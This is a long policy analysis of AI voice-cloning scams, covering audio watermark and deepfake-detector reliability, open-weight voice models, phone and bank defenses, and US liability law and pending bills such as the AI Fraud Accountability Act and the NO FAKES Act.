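ElevenLabs says the classifier also works only on audio from older text-to-speech models. In a 2025 version of the tool's web page, *AI Speech Classifier*, the company warned that the tool could not reliably classify speech from the Eleven v3 model. Speech that this model generated before June 2026 may therefore have no watermark and get past the classifier.

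The Audio Detector now looks for a watermark and, if it finds none, runs the classifier. Either method can produce a positive result. Police who rely on such a result should find out which method produced it, because a watermark is much stronger evidence than the classifier's estimate.

ElevenLabs also attaches C2PA information to some of its audio. Fletcher writes that the company would like to register SynthID as a way to recover this information when it is missing. Software would read the watermark and use it to look up a stored copy. This could work even after a phone call, as long as the watermark was still readable.

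It is not yet clear whether LOVO, Speechify and VEED watermark their audio, attach signed information or offer a detection tool. Their answers to requests 7 and 8 would help settle this. EU law has required many AI voice tools to mark their output since December 2, 2026, but that doesn't show that any particular company complies.

### How often watermarks fail

Published tests mostly cover open watermarks such as AudioSeal, so their failure rates may not apply to SynthID. Ordinary file compression does little harm to the watermark. Kazempourradi and colleagues recovered AudioSeal's complete message from 97.8% of clips after MP3 compression at a common quality. When they put marked music through 20 kinds of processing, including background noise, room echo and simulated phone lines, they recovered the complete message from only 24% of the copies.

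Noise is a serious problem for some watermarks. In *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026), researchers added steady hiss with a hundredth of the power of the original audio. Detection software then found AudioSeal's mark in 52.0% of clips and that of another system, WavMark, in 6.6%, down from 100% for both. The study's own system, DeltaMark, detected its mark in 99.7% of clips, but it also reported a mark in 15.1% of noisy clips that had none.

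Finding a watermark is easier than reading the message in it. In the same noise test, the software recovered AudioSeal's full message from only 34.8% of clips. So an investigator might learn that a company's tool made a recording but be unable to read the number that identifies the particular clip or account.

*Ultrasound Watermark* (2026) describes a watermark for live calls on smartphones. Software detected it in 93% of clean clips, with false alarms on 1% of unmarked ones. It detected the watermark in 80% of clips with echo. When the researchers removed the lowest and highest frequencies, as a phone line does, the software's score for ranking marked clips above unmarked ones fell from 1.00 to 0.76. Random guessing would score 0.5.

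*Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) reports that AudioSeal's detector wrongly found a watermark in 4.3% of 1,000 unaltered human recordings. Kazempourradi and colleagues got no false positives from the detector on 46 unmarked clips, but that is too few to rule out an error rate of 4%. If the rate were that high, a defense lawyer in a criminal case could reasonably challenge a match without other evidence to support it.

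### How often audio detectors fail

Commercial detectors have improved quickly. Podonos, which runs a public ranking, tests them on 4,524 short English clips, half real and half from about 25 voice generators. Two of eight systems were at least 95% accurate in May 2026, and 13 of 28 were by the end of October. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), who all work for the company Neural Defend, report in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* that two of the company's systems led the ranking with three errors each. Podonos did the scoring, though, and kept the correct answers secret.

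Other products did far worse. Hive missed 30.5% of the fakes. Reality Defender, which works with ElevenLabs on real-time detection, rejected 17.2% of the files and flagged 53.7% of the real voices in the rest as fake. Its product may have improved since Podonos tested it. Of the 11 detectors that anyone can download, nine were between 48% and 63% accurate, when guessing would give about 50%. Selvarajan and colleagues blame training data that predates today's voice-cloning systems.

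The test also overstates how well detectors work in some ways. All the real voices come from three public collections, at least one of which supplied speech for a common training set, so some detectors may have learned what those recordings sound like. Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* notes that the clips are all in English and that the test will need updating as new voice generators appear. Podonos has released two telephone versions of the clips but had not published results for them by the October ranking.

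*RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to detect fake voices in more than 100,000 recordings, many of them compressed, noisy or limited to telephone frequencies. The fakes came from ten systems, including ElevenLabs. The organizers measured each detector by its equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where the share of fakes it misses equals the share of real voices it wrongly flags. The best team's rate was 5.10%, compared with 42.6% for an older detector the organizers used as a baseline. The organizers found this setting for each detector afterward, using the correct answers. A bank has to choose its setting in advance, so it would probably see more errors.

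In the most realistic telephone test, described in *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, Microsoft researchers Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues (2025) had 80 people around the world phone a staged call center. Some calls were genuine, and others used AI voices from ten generators, either fed directly into the phone or played through a loudspeaker. When set to wrongly flag 1% of real callers, the most reliable detector missed 11.8% of the directly fed fakes and 23.7% of those played through a loudspeaker. It reached this accuracy only after the researchers trained it on fakes that had gone through real phone calls. They found that such training data generally helped more than a larger model.

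| Test | Audio | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Podonos, best systems | Clean files | 3 in 4,524 clips |
| Luong and colleagues, best team | Many compressed, noisy or limited to phone frequencies | 5.10% equal error rate |
| Delgado and colleagues, fed into the phone | Staged phone calls | 11.8% of fakes missed at 1% false alarms |
| Delgado and colleagues, loudspeaker | Staged phone calls | 23.7% of fakes missed at 1% false alarms |

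Phone calls are difficult partly because the signs of a fake often lie in the high frequencies. *SONAR* (2025) removed more and more of these frequencies, and its detector's error rate rose from about 6% toward 50%. Strong compression also removes detail. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) tested a detector on real-world clips and found an error rate of 8.28% before compression, 8.02% at 48 kilobits per second, and 25.13% at 12. Some phone networks send speech at about 12 kilobits per second, but they use compression methods designed for speech, which may preserve more of what a detector needs.

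Detectors make more errors on fakes from unfamiliar voice generators, even when the audio has not passed through a phone line. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) tested AASIST, a widely used research detector. Its equal error rate rose from 1.73% to 23.7% on fakes from systems it had not been trained on, and to 46.7% when those fakes also went through the telephone network. A much simpler detector, based on the lowest resonance of the speaker's vocal tract, was more stable but still too inaccurate to use alone. Its error rate was 19.8% on familiar fakes and never exceeded 25.0% on unfamiliar ones, whatever the type of compression.

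Detectors have also done badly on fakes that people shared. On a collection from 2024, a standard measure of how well they separate real voices from fake ones fell by about half, according to *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026). The best commercial systems have probably made up much of this drop since then, but each new voice model could set them back again.

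### A warning during the call

ElevenLabs' watermark cannot currently warn someone who answers a scam call. They would have to record the voice, sign in to a website and upload the file during the call. A phone company could check calls automatically if it had software to read the watermark, but ElevenLabs says no other platform can read it yet.

An audio detector is more practical for this purpose because it can check voices from any tool. Several systems in the Podonos ranking reportedly analyze a clip in less than a tenth of a second, so speed is not the main obstacle. But a detector needs enough speech, and Delgado and colleagues tested theirs on 2 to 15 seconds. Deborah Del Mastro heard the suspected clone of her daughter's voice only briefly, so a detector might have had just a few seconds of speech to analyze.

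False warnings would be common. Someone who gets five genuine calls a day would receive about 18 false warnings a year from a detector that wrongly flags 1% of real voices:

5 × 365 × 1% = 18.25

Many people would learn to ignore a detector's warnings. Businesses can use the same detector more easily, because a bank employee who sees a warning can ask another security question before moving money.

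Software could also confirm that a caller is genuine. *CallShield* (2026) proposes authenticating callers through the audio of the call. This would work even if a criminal's voice tool added no watermark, but the real relative would need the system too, and a grandchild calling from a borrowed phone would look like an impostor.

### Evidence after the call

Police can take more time and try several tools, but they need a recording to test, and most people do not record their phone calls. Hassan mentions no recording in the New Hampshire case in which three families lost about $20,000. Without one, no watermark or detector could settle whether the voices were cloned. Police could test voicemails or the recordings that many banks and call centers make.

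A seized computer could provide the best evidence. If the criminal kept the original audio file, it might still have its signed information and an undamaged watermark, and police could compare the recording with what the victim remembers.

Once police know which tool made a recording, they still have to find out who used it. ElevenLabs says its systems can trace audio to the account that generated it, and Fletcher adds that each file gets its own watermark pattern, which could help. The public Audio Detector shows only whether the audio came from ElevenLabs, so police would have to ask the company which account generated it. They would then have to find the person behind the account, who may have signed up with a false name.

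A company could also trace audio without a watermark by storing a digital fingerprint of everything it generates. A fingerprint is a compact description that software calculates from the sound and compares with the stored ones. In Kazempourradi and colleagues' test with 20 kinds of processing, the fingerprint system Chromaprint identified 67% of the copies, compared with 24% for AudioSeal. The test used music, so results for short voice clips could differ.

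False matches become more likely as the collection grows, as with ElevenLabs' no-go list. If software wrongly matches two unrelated clips once in every 10 million comparisons, a search of 10 million clips will produce one false match on average. Police would then need payment records, login times or other evidence to avoid accusing the wrong customer.

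## Would stricter rules at these companies stop the scammers?

Stricter rules at the four companies Hassan wrote to would probably stop some scammers, but others would switch to a different tool, such as a website with fewer checks or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the maker's supervision. In their makers' own tests, some of these models copy a voice about as closely as ElevenLabs does. Phone companies, banks and families can stop a scam whichever tool made the voice, although the companies' figures for these defenses mostly cover all scams, not just those with cloned voices.

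### Where a scammer could go instead

If ElevenLabs started requiring a live recording of the speaker for every clone, a scammer could try another website, such as one that only requires users to tick a box. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard*, a public ranking of text-to-speech models, listed 84 models around the middle of 2026. Some come from the same company and not all clone voices, but Hassan's four companies are a small part of the market.

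A law that covered every hosted service would make that move harder, but 15 of the 84 models are open-weight. The maker of such a model cannot read what users type, ban them or take back the copies they have downloaded. This is the most serious objection to Hassan's approach, because nearly every safeguard she asks about works only if a company runs the tool and can refuse requests.

How much the objection matters depends on how many scammers give up when a company blocks them:

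reduction in scams = share that use the regulated companies × share blocked × share of blocked scammers who give up

Suppose 60% of cloned-voice scams used the regulated companies' tools and new checks blocked 80% of those. If a quarter of the blocked scammers gave up, the number of scams would fall by 12%. If three-quarters gave up, it would fall by 36%. These numbers are invented to illustrate how much the effect of the checks could depend on how many blocked scammers give up.

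### How good the open-weight models are

Three developers compared their models with ElevenLabs in 2026. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) presents a model that the French company Mistral released in March. Native speakers compared its clones with ElevenLabs clones without knowing which was which. *MOSS-TTSD* (2026) describes an open-source model for generating dialogue. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) presents a November model from the San Francisco company Zyphra that can generate speech in real time on a laptop or phone. The last two developers used software to measure how closely each clone matched the original voice and how many words it got wrong.

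| Source | ElevenLabs model | Result for the developer's model | Result for ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Voxtral TTS* | Flash v2.5 | Preferred in 68.4% of cloning comparisons | Preferred in the rest |
| *MOSS-TTSD*, English | v3 | Similarity 0.73, word errors 9.9% | Similarity 0.67, word errors 8.2% |
| Clark and colleagues, clean samples | v4 | Similarity 83.1, word errors 2.6% | Similarity 82.9, word errors 2.1% |

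Clark and colleagues also tested everyday recordings, which are closer to what a scammer would find online. Their model got 5.0% of the words wrong, compared with 3.0% for ElevenLabs.

The similarity scores probably overstate how well Zyphra's model clones voices, because the developers tuned it with the same scoring software they used in the test. In their full test of 35 languages, its clones averaged 81.2 for similarity to the sample, while genuine recordings of the same speakers averaged only 73.8. A clone cannot sound more like a person than that person does, so the score must partly measure something other than likeness to the speaker.

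Listeners' preferences have a similar weakness, because people may choose the more polished voice even when the other one is genuine. *FlashLabs Chroma 1.0* (2026) compares ElevenLabs with Chroma, another cloning model. Listeners preferred ElevenLabs audio to the real recording in 46 of 50 comparisons. They also found ElevenLabs more natural than Chroma by 57.2% to 24.4%, but the two were nearly tied on similarity to the original speaker.

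The independent evidence covers naturalness rather than cloning, so it bears more on stock voices. Visitors to the Artificial Analysis website hear two voices read the same text and vote for the more natural one. The site turns the votes into Elo scores, the rating system that chess players use. The best open-weight model had 1117 points and the overall leader had 1224. By the usual Elo formula, listeners would prefer the leader about 65% of the time:

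1 / (1 + 10^(−107/400)) = 0.65

A gap of that size is unlikely to protect many victims, since a scammer only needs a voice good enough for a short phone call.

### What safeguards the makers add

Mistral released Voxtral for download without the component that processes a sample of a new voice, according to vLLM's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, a guide for people who run AI models themselves. The public version therefore cannot clone voices as released, and the 68.4% result does not apply to it. Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* reports that customers who want a new voice have to use Mistral's own platform. Mistral can monitor cloning there, but it can also charge for it, so its motive may have been commercial.

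This would not hinder a scammer who poses as a bank clerk, because the download includes 20 preset voices. On the download page, *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, Mistral tells users that they are responsible for obeying the law and avoiding misuse. The license also bars commercial use because the recordings behind the preset voices carried that restriction, but a criminal would ignore it.

Zyphra released its model with the code for running and training it. The main text of the report by Clark and colleagues does not mention a consent check, a watermark or any other safeguard against misuse. Even when a developer includes a safeguard, people who run the model on their own computers may be able to remove it.

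In October 2026, Mistral launched a successor, Voxtral 3, but did not offer it for download (Bartlett, 2026, *Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers*). The company now directs customers to a newer model, according to its documentation page, *Voxtral TTS*. But it cannot recall the copies of the March model that people already have, and the download page showed 86,736 downloads in a single month.

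### Why many scammers might not switch

Running a model yourself takes some technical skill, unlike opening an account on a website, which takes minutes. NCC Group's researchers demonstrated live voice conversion using only a laptop, but they were security specialists. A criminal who makes a few calls a week may not bother to learn, and might go back to sobbing on the phone in their own voice.

Time probably matters more to a scammer than the price of generating speech. Slator reports that Mistral charges $0.016 per 1,000 characters, so a 30-second message of roughly 450 characters would cost less than a cent. But if a consent check added ten minutes to each clone, a group that made 50 clones a day would need more than eight extra hours.

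That delay could also push a large group to switch to an open-weight model, because it would have to set up the model only once but would face the check with every clone. *Fighting Back*, a July 2026 staff report on scams by Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee, says that as many as 150 scam centers, mainly in Southeast Asia, may hold up to 300,000 trafficked workers. An organization of that size can afford a technician to set up the model.

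Smaller groups that lack technical skill may be able to buy software that requires little of it. The committee's staff describe a lawsuit in which Google accused a Chinese group called Darcula of supplying software for mass text-message scams. The software's interface was simple enough for criminals with little technical skill to text millions of phone numbers. Someone could package an open-weight voice model in the same way, although the staff do not report a case of this.

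Scammers who use hosted services leave records, such as payment details, that the police can ask for. The police would lose this evidence if strict checks drove careful criminals to software that leaves no such records with a company.

There is little evidence about which tools criminals choose. ElevenLabs banned the account behind the fake Biden audio, and the "Klub Romantis" network used ChatGPT, so both relied on hosted services. But the Biden audio was not a fraud for money, and the "Klub Romantis" case did not involve a cloned voice. Misuse of hosted services is also the most likely to come to light, because the company can detect and publicize it, whereas nobody can do that when a criminal runs a model at home. Hassan does not identify the voice tool in any of the fraud cases she describes, so those cases cannot show how many scammers stricter rules would affect.

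### Stopping the call

The fake kidnapping of Deborah Del Mastro's daughter began with a call from an unknown number. Phone companies and phone makers can intervene at that point without knowing anything about the voice.

Under a 2019 law, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires US phone companies to use a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The caller's phone company adds a digital signature to the call, and the recipient's company checks it. This makes it harder for a scammer to display a grandchild's or a bank's number. Industry representatives told House Financial Services Committee staff that large carriers have mostly adopted the system, but that smaller ones lag well behind and scammers exploit the gaps.

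The signature verifies the phone number, not who is speaking, so a scammer who calls from a number they control can pass the check. The check might therefore have made no difference to Del Mastro.

Carriers flag or block about 45 billion scam calls a year, and wireless companies blocked 55 billion spam and scam texts in 2024. These totals do not show what share of scams the companies stop, because they leave out the calls and texts that got through. A flagged call may still ring, and the recipient can ignore the warning.

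Call screening on the phone itself deals with unknown numbers more directly. Since 2025, iPhone owners have been able to make unknown callers give their name and reason for calling before the phone rings. The man who called Del Mastro would have had to invent a believable reason or leave a voicemail. Screening is less useful when a scammer displays a number from the victim's contacts, but STIR/SHAKEN should help in those cases. The committee's staff give no figure for how many scams screening prevents.

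### Code words and calling back

Kimberly Hyun, who studies voices and persuasion at the University of Cincinnati, told Arshad that families should agree on a code word. Her research suggests that people become less guarded when a voice resembles one they know. A code word lets them check the caller without relying on the voice, so it works equally well against a clone, a live voice conversion or a human impersonator.

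A code word only helps if the family has a chance to ask for it, which Del Mastro did not have. A scammer can also claim that the relative is too badly hurt to talk. The family could hang up if they don't hear the code word, but that is a hard decision for a parent who believes a child's life is at stake.

Calling the relative on their usual number is a stronger check, because the scammer does not control who answers. Such a call ended the deception in Del Mastro's case, but only after she had sent the money. The man had asked her early on whether anyone was with her, perhaps because a second person could have made that call. Arshad cites no data on how often either method works.

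Calling back also protects against scams that involve no voice. In December 2025, an Arkansas school district wired $3.2 million to criminals who had emailed its finance director from an address one letter different from a contractor's. The district recovered most of the money. A call to the contractor's usual number could have exposed the fraud, which no rule for voice-cloning companies would have prevented.

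### Stopping the payment

Del Mastro sent the money from several places, so more than one business had a chance to question her. Banks and payment apps use small delays and extra steps, called "friction," to give customers time to think. They may show a warning, ask the customer to confirm they know the recipient, or block the payment.

Older systems followed fixed rules, such as flagging any payment above a certain amount, so criminals learned to stay just below the limit. Newer systems compare a payment with the customer's usual behavior, and might flag an urgent transfer to Mexico by someone who had never sent money there. But a parent who believes a kidnapper is waiting may click past any warning. The committee's staff write that a trained employee can be especially good at breaking a scammer's influence over a customer.

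The clearest figure comes from the payment service Cash App. Its parent company, Block, reported that the app's "Confirmed Scam Rate" fell by nearly 70% between December 2024 and May 2025, after Block adjusted its systems for warning customers and blocking payments. A rate is more informative than a total of blocked payments, but Block measured this one without an outside check, and it covers every kind of scam. Some criminals may also have asked their victims to use another app, so total losses probably fell by less. Payment companies therefore also face the problem of scammers moving elsewhere, but a scammer who changes apps still has to get past the next company's checks.

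A criminal can also use a fake voice to get past a bank's voice login, as the Vice reporter's demonstration showed. In April 2026, law enforcement officials told Republicans on the House committee that companies should use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from the customer's phone. A cloned voice alone would then not be enough to log in. Banks have a strong incentive to fix this weakness because they generally have to repay money that a stranger takes from an account without permission.

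### The House report and the banks

The committee's Republicans argue in *Fighting Back* that industries should share responsibility for stopping scams. A scam may begin with an advertisement or a phone call and end with a bank transfer, so each company sees only part of it. They want a coordinated national strategy that includes technology companies, phone companies, banks and the police.

Several of the 16 recommendations from the House Financial Services Committee Republicans would add duties outside banking. The FCC and the Federal Trade Commission would consider requiring companies to monitor and authenticate messages more closely and to remove scammers. Online platforms would have to verify their advertisers. For banks, the Republicans mainly recommend more freedom, such as clearer permission to share information and to hold funds when a bank suspects fraud. They also propose running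 a national awareness campaign and measuring whether it works.

None of the recommendations is specifically for companies that make AI voices, although one is for all private companies to adopt policies against scams. The omission is notable because the staff warn that criminals can clone voices "indistinguishable from real distress calls". The listening experiments don't fully support that claim, since people recognized many clones as fake.

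The Republicans do not propose that banks share victims' losses. US banks generally don't have to repay customers who were tricked into sending money themselves. The staff defend this rule, arguing that guaranteed refunds would make customers less careful and encourage some to stage a scam and split the money with an accomplice. Some other countries make companies pay in certain cases.

Banks welcomed the report. Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association, said it "rightly highlights" the roles of technology platforms, phone companies and the police as well as banks, according to ABA Banking Journal's *House Republicans propose whole-of-ecosystem approach to combat fraud, scams* (2026). He strongly supported tougher protections on phone networks. In the Consumer Bankers Association's *CBA Commends U.S. House Financial Services Committee Report on Combatting Financial Fraud*,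 the group's president, Lindsey Johnson, said banks spend billions of dollars a year fighting fraud, while criminals "exploit gaps across other industries".

The banks' support is unsurprising, because the recommendations would give them more flexibility and put much of the new burden on other industries. The banks are right that they often see a scam only at the end, but that makes them some of the last companies able to stop the payment. Neither Nichols nor Johnson promised customers any new protection in their statements.

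## Who is liable now, and what would pending laws change?

A scammer who uses a cloned voice to get money already breaks US law. The company that made the voice tool usually does not, because no federal law specifically requires it to check for consent or look for fraud. The AI Fraud Accountability Act, a bill in Congress, would create a new crime for scammers but no duty for toolmakers. Another bill, the NO FAKES Act, could make some toolmakers liable to the people whose voices they copy, but not to the people who lose money.

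### What the scammer is liable for

The main federal charge is wire fraud, which means using phone calls, the internet or other electronic communication across state or national borders in a scheme to get money by deception. The maximum sentence is 20 years, or 30 if the fraud affects a bank. Prosecutors have to prove the deception, but not how the caller produced the voice.

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024) also prohibits posing as a government agency, a business or one of their officials or agents. The FTC can seek refunds for victims and civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. The rule applies to a caller who falsely claims to be a police officer or a bank clerk, whatever voice they use, but not to one who only claims to be someone's grandson, because it does not cover impersonation of private individuals.

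In March 2024, the FTC proposed to close that gap. Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, cited voice cloning as one reason in an FTC statement. The FTC Act already bans deceptive business practices in general, but a specific rule makes it easier to recover money. The agency held a hearing on January 17, 2025, the latest step listed in *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments*, a timeline kept by the advocacy group Truth in Advertising. The FTC does not appear to have adopted the proposal.

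The FCC ruled in February 2024, weeks after the fake Biden robocall, that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. This 1991 law generally bans calls with an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the recipient has agreed to them. Recipients can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. The ruling clearly covers a cloned voice in a recorded message. Its effect on live voice conversion is less certain, because a person is speaking and software only changes the sound. Since a 2025 Supreme Court decision, judges in private lawsuits no longer have to follow the FCC's reading of the law. The agency's $6 million fine over the Biden calls was for faking the caller ID, not for using an AI voice.

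All these laws depend on finding the scammer. Deborah Del Mastro can't use the right to sue for $1,500 if nobody can identify the man who phoned her. A voice-cloning company is easier to identify and usually has some money, so victims and regulators have a reason to ask whether it is liable too.

### When a toolmaker could be liable

US courts have long held that a company can break the FTC Act by giving others the means to deceive the public. The FTC's March 2024 proposal would have added this principle to the impersonation rule. It would have applied to anyone who supplied goods or services with "knowledge or reason to know" that customers would use them for illegal impersonation. Under the "reason to know" standard, a company could not have escaped liability by ignoring obvious signs.

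Technology groups objected, according to an FTC notice in the Federal Register (2024). The trade groups Consumer Technology Association and TechNet questioned whether the provision would oblige companies to police misuse and discourage them from developing useful products. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz disputed the FTC's claim that the provision would add no compliance costs. TechFreedom, a think tank, questioned whether it could apply to AI tools covered by Section 230, which shields online services from liability for other people's content. Courts have not settled how far Section 230 protects AI-generated content.

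Andreessen Horowitz and the Software & Information Industry Association supported a ban on impersonating individuals but objected to making suppliers liable. In December 2024, while Khan was still in charge, the FTC decided not to proceed with the supplier provision "at this time". It gave no reason beyond "further consideration".

The FTC took a narrower view of suppliers' liability a year later, in a case about an AI writing service called Rytr. On December 22, 2025, it lifted a 2024 ban on Rytr offering a tool that generated customer reviews, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025). The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* describes three situations in which a supplier may be liable for a customer's deception:

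- The supplier provides the deceptive marketing material itself.
- The product is inherently deceptive.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law.

Rytr's records showed that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. But the FTC's original complaint did not allege that Rytr knew, or should have known, that anyone was using the reviews to deceive people. The order also quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who had argued that the case against Rytr would equally condemn the makers of pencils, printers and smartphones.

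That comparison does not fit a hosted voice tool well, because a pencil maker cannot see what customers write or cut them off. It fits an open-weight model better, because its maker cannot do those things either.

Voice cloning has many legitimate uses, so a case against one of the four companies Hassan wrote to would probably have to rely on what the company knew. She told all four that scammers misuse tools like theirs, but the FTC's test concerns knowledge of the particular customer. A company would be more exposed if its software flagged an account for repeatedly generating pleas for bail money and it kept serving that account. This gives companies a reason to monitor users less closely, since what they learn may add to their liability. The "reason to know" standard reduces that problem only if regulators are willing to enforce it.

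Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America criticized the Rytr decision in his July 2026 testimony to the Senate Aging Committee, calling it part of the "corporate pardons" for technology companies. His group addressed its complaint about Speechify to the FTC and to state attorneys general, who can enforce their states' consumer protection laws and do not have to follow the FTC's view.

### What a contract can shift to the user

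Hassan's tenth request is about contracts. Online services commonly require users to promise that they have the rights to whatever they upload, and to cover the company's costs if that promise is false (an indemnity). Many services also cap what the company would owe.

An indemnity from a film studio or an advertiser may be worth a lot, but one from a scammer using a false name is worth almost nothing. These terms also do not bind the victim of a scam call, who never agreed to them. The victim would still need a legal basis to sue the company, and courts are often reluctant to hold a business responsible for a customer's crime against a stranger.

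### Lehrman v. Lovo

Voice actors have a more direct claim when a company itself copies and sells their voices. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage say LOVO did this after hiring them through Fiverr, a freelance marketplace.

According to Lehrman and Sage's complaint, an anonymous user hired Lehrman in May 2020 and told him the recordings were for "research purposes only". LOVO's lawyers later identified the user as a LOVO employee. Another user, allegedly a LOVO co-founder, told Sage in 2019 that she was reading test scripts for radio ads and that the recordings were for internal use only. Lehrman received $1,200 and Sage $400. They later heard a podcast narrated in what sounded like Lehrman's voice, and found LOVO offering subscribers voices called "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman". LOVO replied that it had permission and that sales of the two voices were negligible.

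The judge let part of the case go ahead on July 10, 2025. At that stage he had to assume that the actors' allegations were true, and Oetken (2025), in *Opinion and Order*, ruled only on whether the law would give them a remedy. He allowed these claims:

- **Breach of contract.** The Fiverr messages described the recordings, the price and the limits on their use, which was enough for a written contract. It did not matter that LOVO's representatives had used screen names.
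- **New York voice rights.** Sections 50 and 51 of the state's Civil Rights Law restrict the commercial use of a person's voice without written consent.
- **Consumer protection.** The actors could also sue under New York's laws against deceptive business practices.

He dismissed the federal trademark claims and most of the copyright claims, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025). US copyright protects a recording but not the sound of a voice, so a clone that says new words does not normally infringe copyright. Sage could still sue over LOVO's use of her original recording.

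The actors revised their complaint on July 31, 2025, and LOVO asked the judge to dismiss their claim that training AI on the recordings infringed copyright, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The judge was due to hear that request on June 16, 2026, but LOVO's bankruptcy filing automatically halted the lawsuit. On May 28, he paused the case "pending further order", as quoted in the blog's *Berkeley-based AI company Lovo files for bankruptcy* (2026). It appears to have remained paused since.

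Even if the actors win, they may collect little. The Miami Herald's *AI voice cloning firm Lovo Inc. collapses in Chapter 7 bankruptcy* reports that Lovo's bankruptcy is listed as a "no-asset" case, with little or no money for creditors.

Other judges have refused to dismiss voice claims at an early stage. In October 2026, a California judge let former NPR host David Greene continue his suit against Google over an AI voice in its NotebookLM product (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*). In November, musicians suing the AI music company Suno over their voices and likenesses won a similar ruling (Houghton, 2026, *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*).

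These plaintiffs object to what the companies themselves did with their voices. If a LOVO customer cloned someone's voice, that person would have a harder case, because LOVO could blame the customer. Someone who lost money to the clone could not rely on New York's voice rights, which belong to the person whose voice was cloned.

### The AI Fraud Accountability Act

Senators Tim Sheehy, a Republican, and Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Democrat, introduced the *AI Fraud Accountability Act of 2026* as S. 3982 on March 4, six weeks before Hassan wrote her letters. The bill would make it a crime to pose as someone in a "digital impersonation" with intent to defraud a person of money, documents or anything else of value.

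A digital impersonation is computer-generated or altered audio or video that a reasonable person could not tell from the real thing. The person depicted may be real or imaginary, so the offense would cover a stock voice used for an invented girlfriend as well as a clone of a grandchild's voice. A defendant might argue that a crude clone falls outside the definition, since listeners in experiments often recognized clones as fake.

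The maximum prison sentence would be three years, compared with 20 for wire fraud. Prosecutors would also have to prove that the criminal used technology to make the voice, which wire fraud does not require. They would therefore have little reason to use the new offense alone when they could charge wire fraud. It might still be useful as an additional charge, and courts would have to order convicted scammers to forfeit the proceeds.

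The bill's civil provisions would probably change more. The FTC could treat a digital impersonation as a violation of one of its rules, which would make it easier for the agency to seek money from scammers who pose as relatives. That would close much of the gap in the current impersonation rule.

The offense would also apply to people outside the United States. Wire fraud law can already apply to many foreign scammers who phone American victims, so the harder problem is getting other countries to arrest them. To help with this, the FTC would have 90 days to list the ten countries where most of these frauds against Americans originate, and could then make cooperation agreements with them.

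The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal technical standards agency, would also convene a working group on how to recognize, prevent and trace digital impersonations. It would have to publish recommendations within a year and review them annually. The bill names banks, phone companies, retailers, health care and digital platforms among the industries to be represented. It does not name voice-tool companies, although the group must also include experts in generating or detecting AI impersonations.

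The bill would not bind the four companies in their ordinary business. The crime it defines is posing as someone with intent to defraud, which a company does not do by selling a voice tool. The bill would not require consent checks, monitoring or watermarks, and following NIST's recommendations would be voluntary.

Biometric Update calls Hassan's letters and the bill complementary because she is gathering the information Congress would need to decide whether voluntary safeguards work. The letters do complement the bill's working group, which could use the companies' answers. But the bill would not require anyone to improve the safeguards if those answers showed they were failing.

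This may help explain the bill's broad support. Its backers include Microsoft, the Business Software Alliance, the Bank Policy Institute, AARP and the Center for AI Safety, according to Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester's office. Representative Vern Buchanan, a Republican who introduced the House version with the Democrat Darren Soto, argues that the law has to catch up with technology. In *The AI Fraud Accountability Act Makes Clear That If You Use AI*, published by his office, he promises that people who defraud Americans with AI "will be prosecuted", though wire fraud law already allows such prosecutions. To meet free speech concerns, the bill protects parody, satire and journalism.

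S. 3982 went to the Senate Commerce Committee in March. PolicyRisk's bill-tracking page, *AI Fraud Accountability Act of 2026*, still listed it as "Introduced" at the end of August, and it was apparently still pending in December. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act would give people a federal property right in their own voice and visual likeness. Anyone could demand that an online platform remove an unauthorized AI replica of them. The bill would also hold liable those who distribute such replicas or provide services "primarily designed" to create them, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Judiciary Committee Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026). Online services that do not make a good-faith effort to comply could face penalties of up to $750,000 per unauthorized work.

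For the companies Hassan wrote to, much depends on the words "primarily designed". ElevenLabs could point to its dubbing, narration and customer service business and argue that its product is not primarily designed for unauthorized cloning. VEED could make the same argument about its video editor. Speechify might have more trouble explaining its offer to "clone anyone's voice in seconds", but it also has a large business in reading documents aloud. The test would more clearly cover a website that existed to imitate celebrities without their permission.

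The bill might still encourage companies to adopt consent checks, because a company that confirms the speaker's consent can more easily show that its service is not designed to make unauthorized copies. But only the person whose voice was copied, or someone such as a record label that holds rights to that voice, could sue. If a criminal did clone the voice of Del Mastro's daughter, the daughter might have a claim, but Del Mastro, who lost the money, would not.

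Supporters argue that people should control their own voices. SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, gathered more than 16,000 signatures for an open letter supporting the bill, and YouTube and TikTok also back it. Opponents worry about lawful speech. NetChoice, a technology industry group, argues that platforms would remove too much to avoid penalties and that users would struggle to get lawful material restored. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a similar objection to the 2025 version and warned that the bill could make it easier to unmask anonymous speakers.

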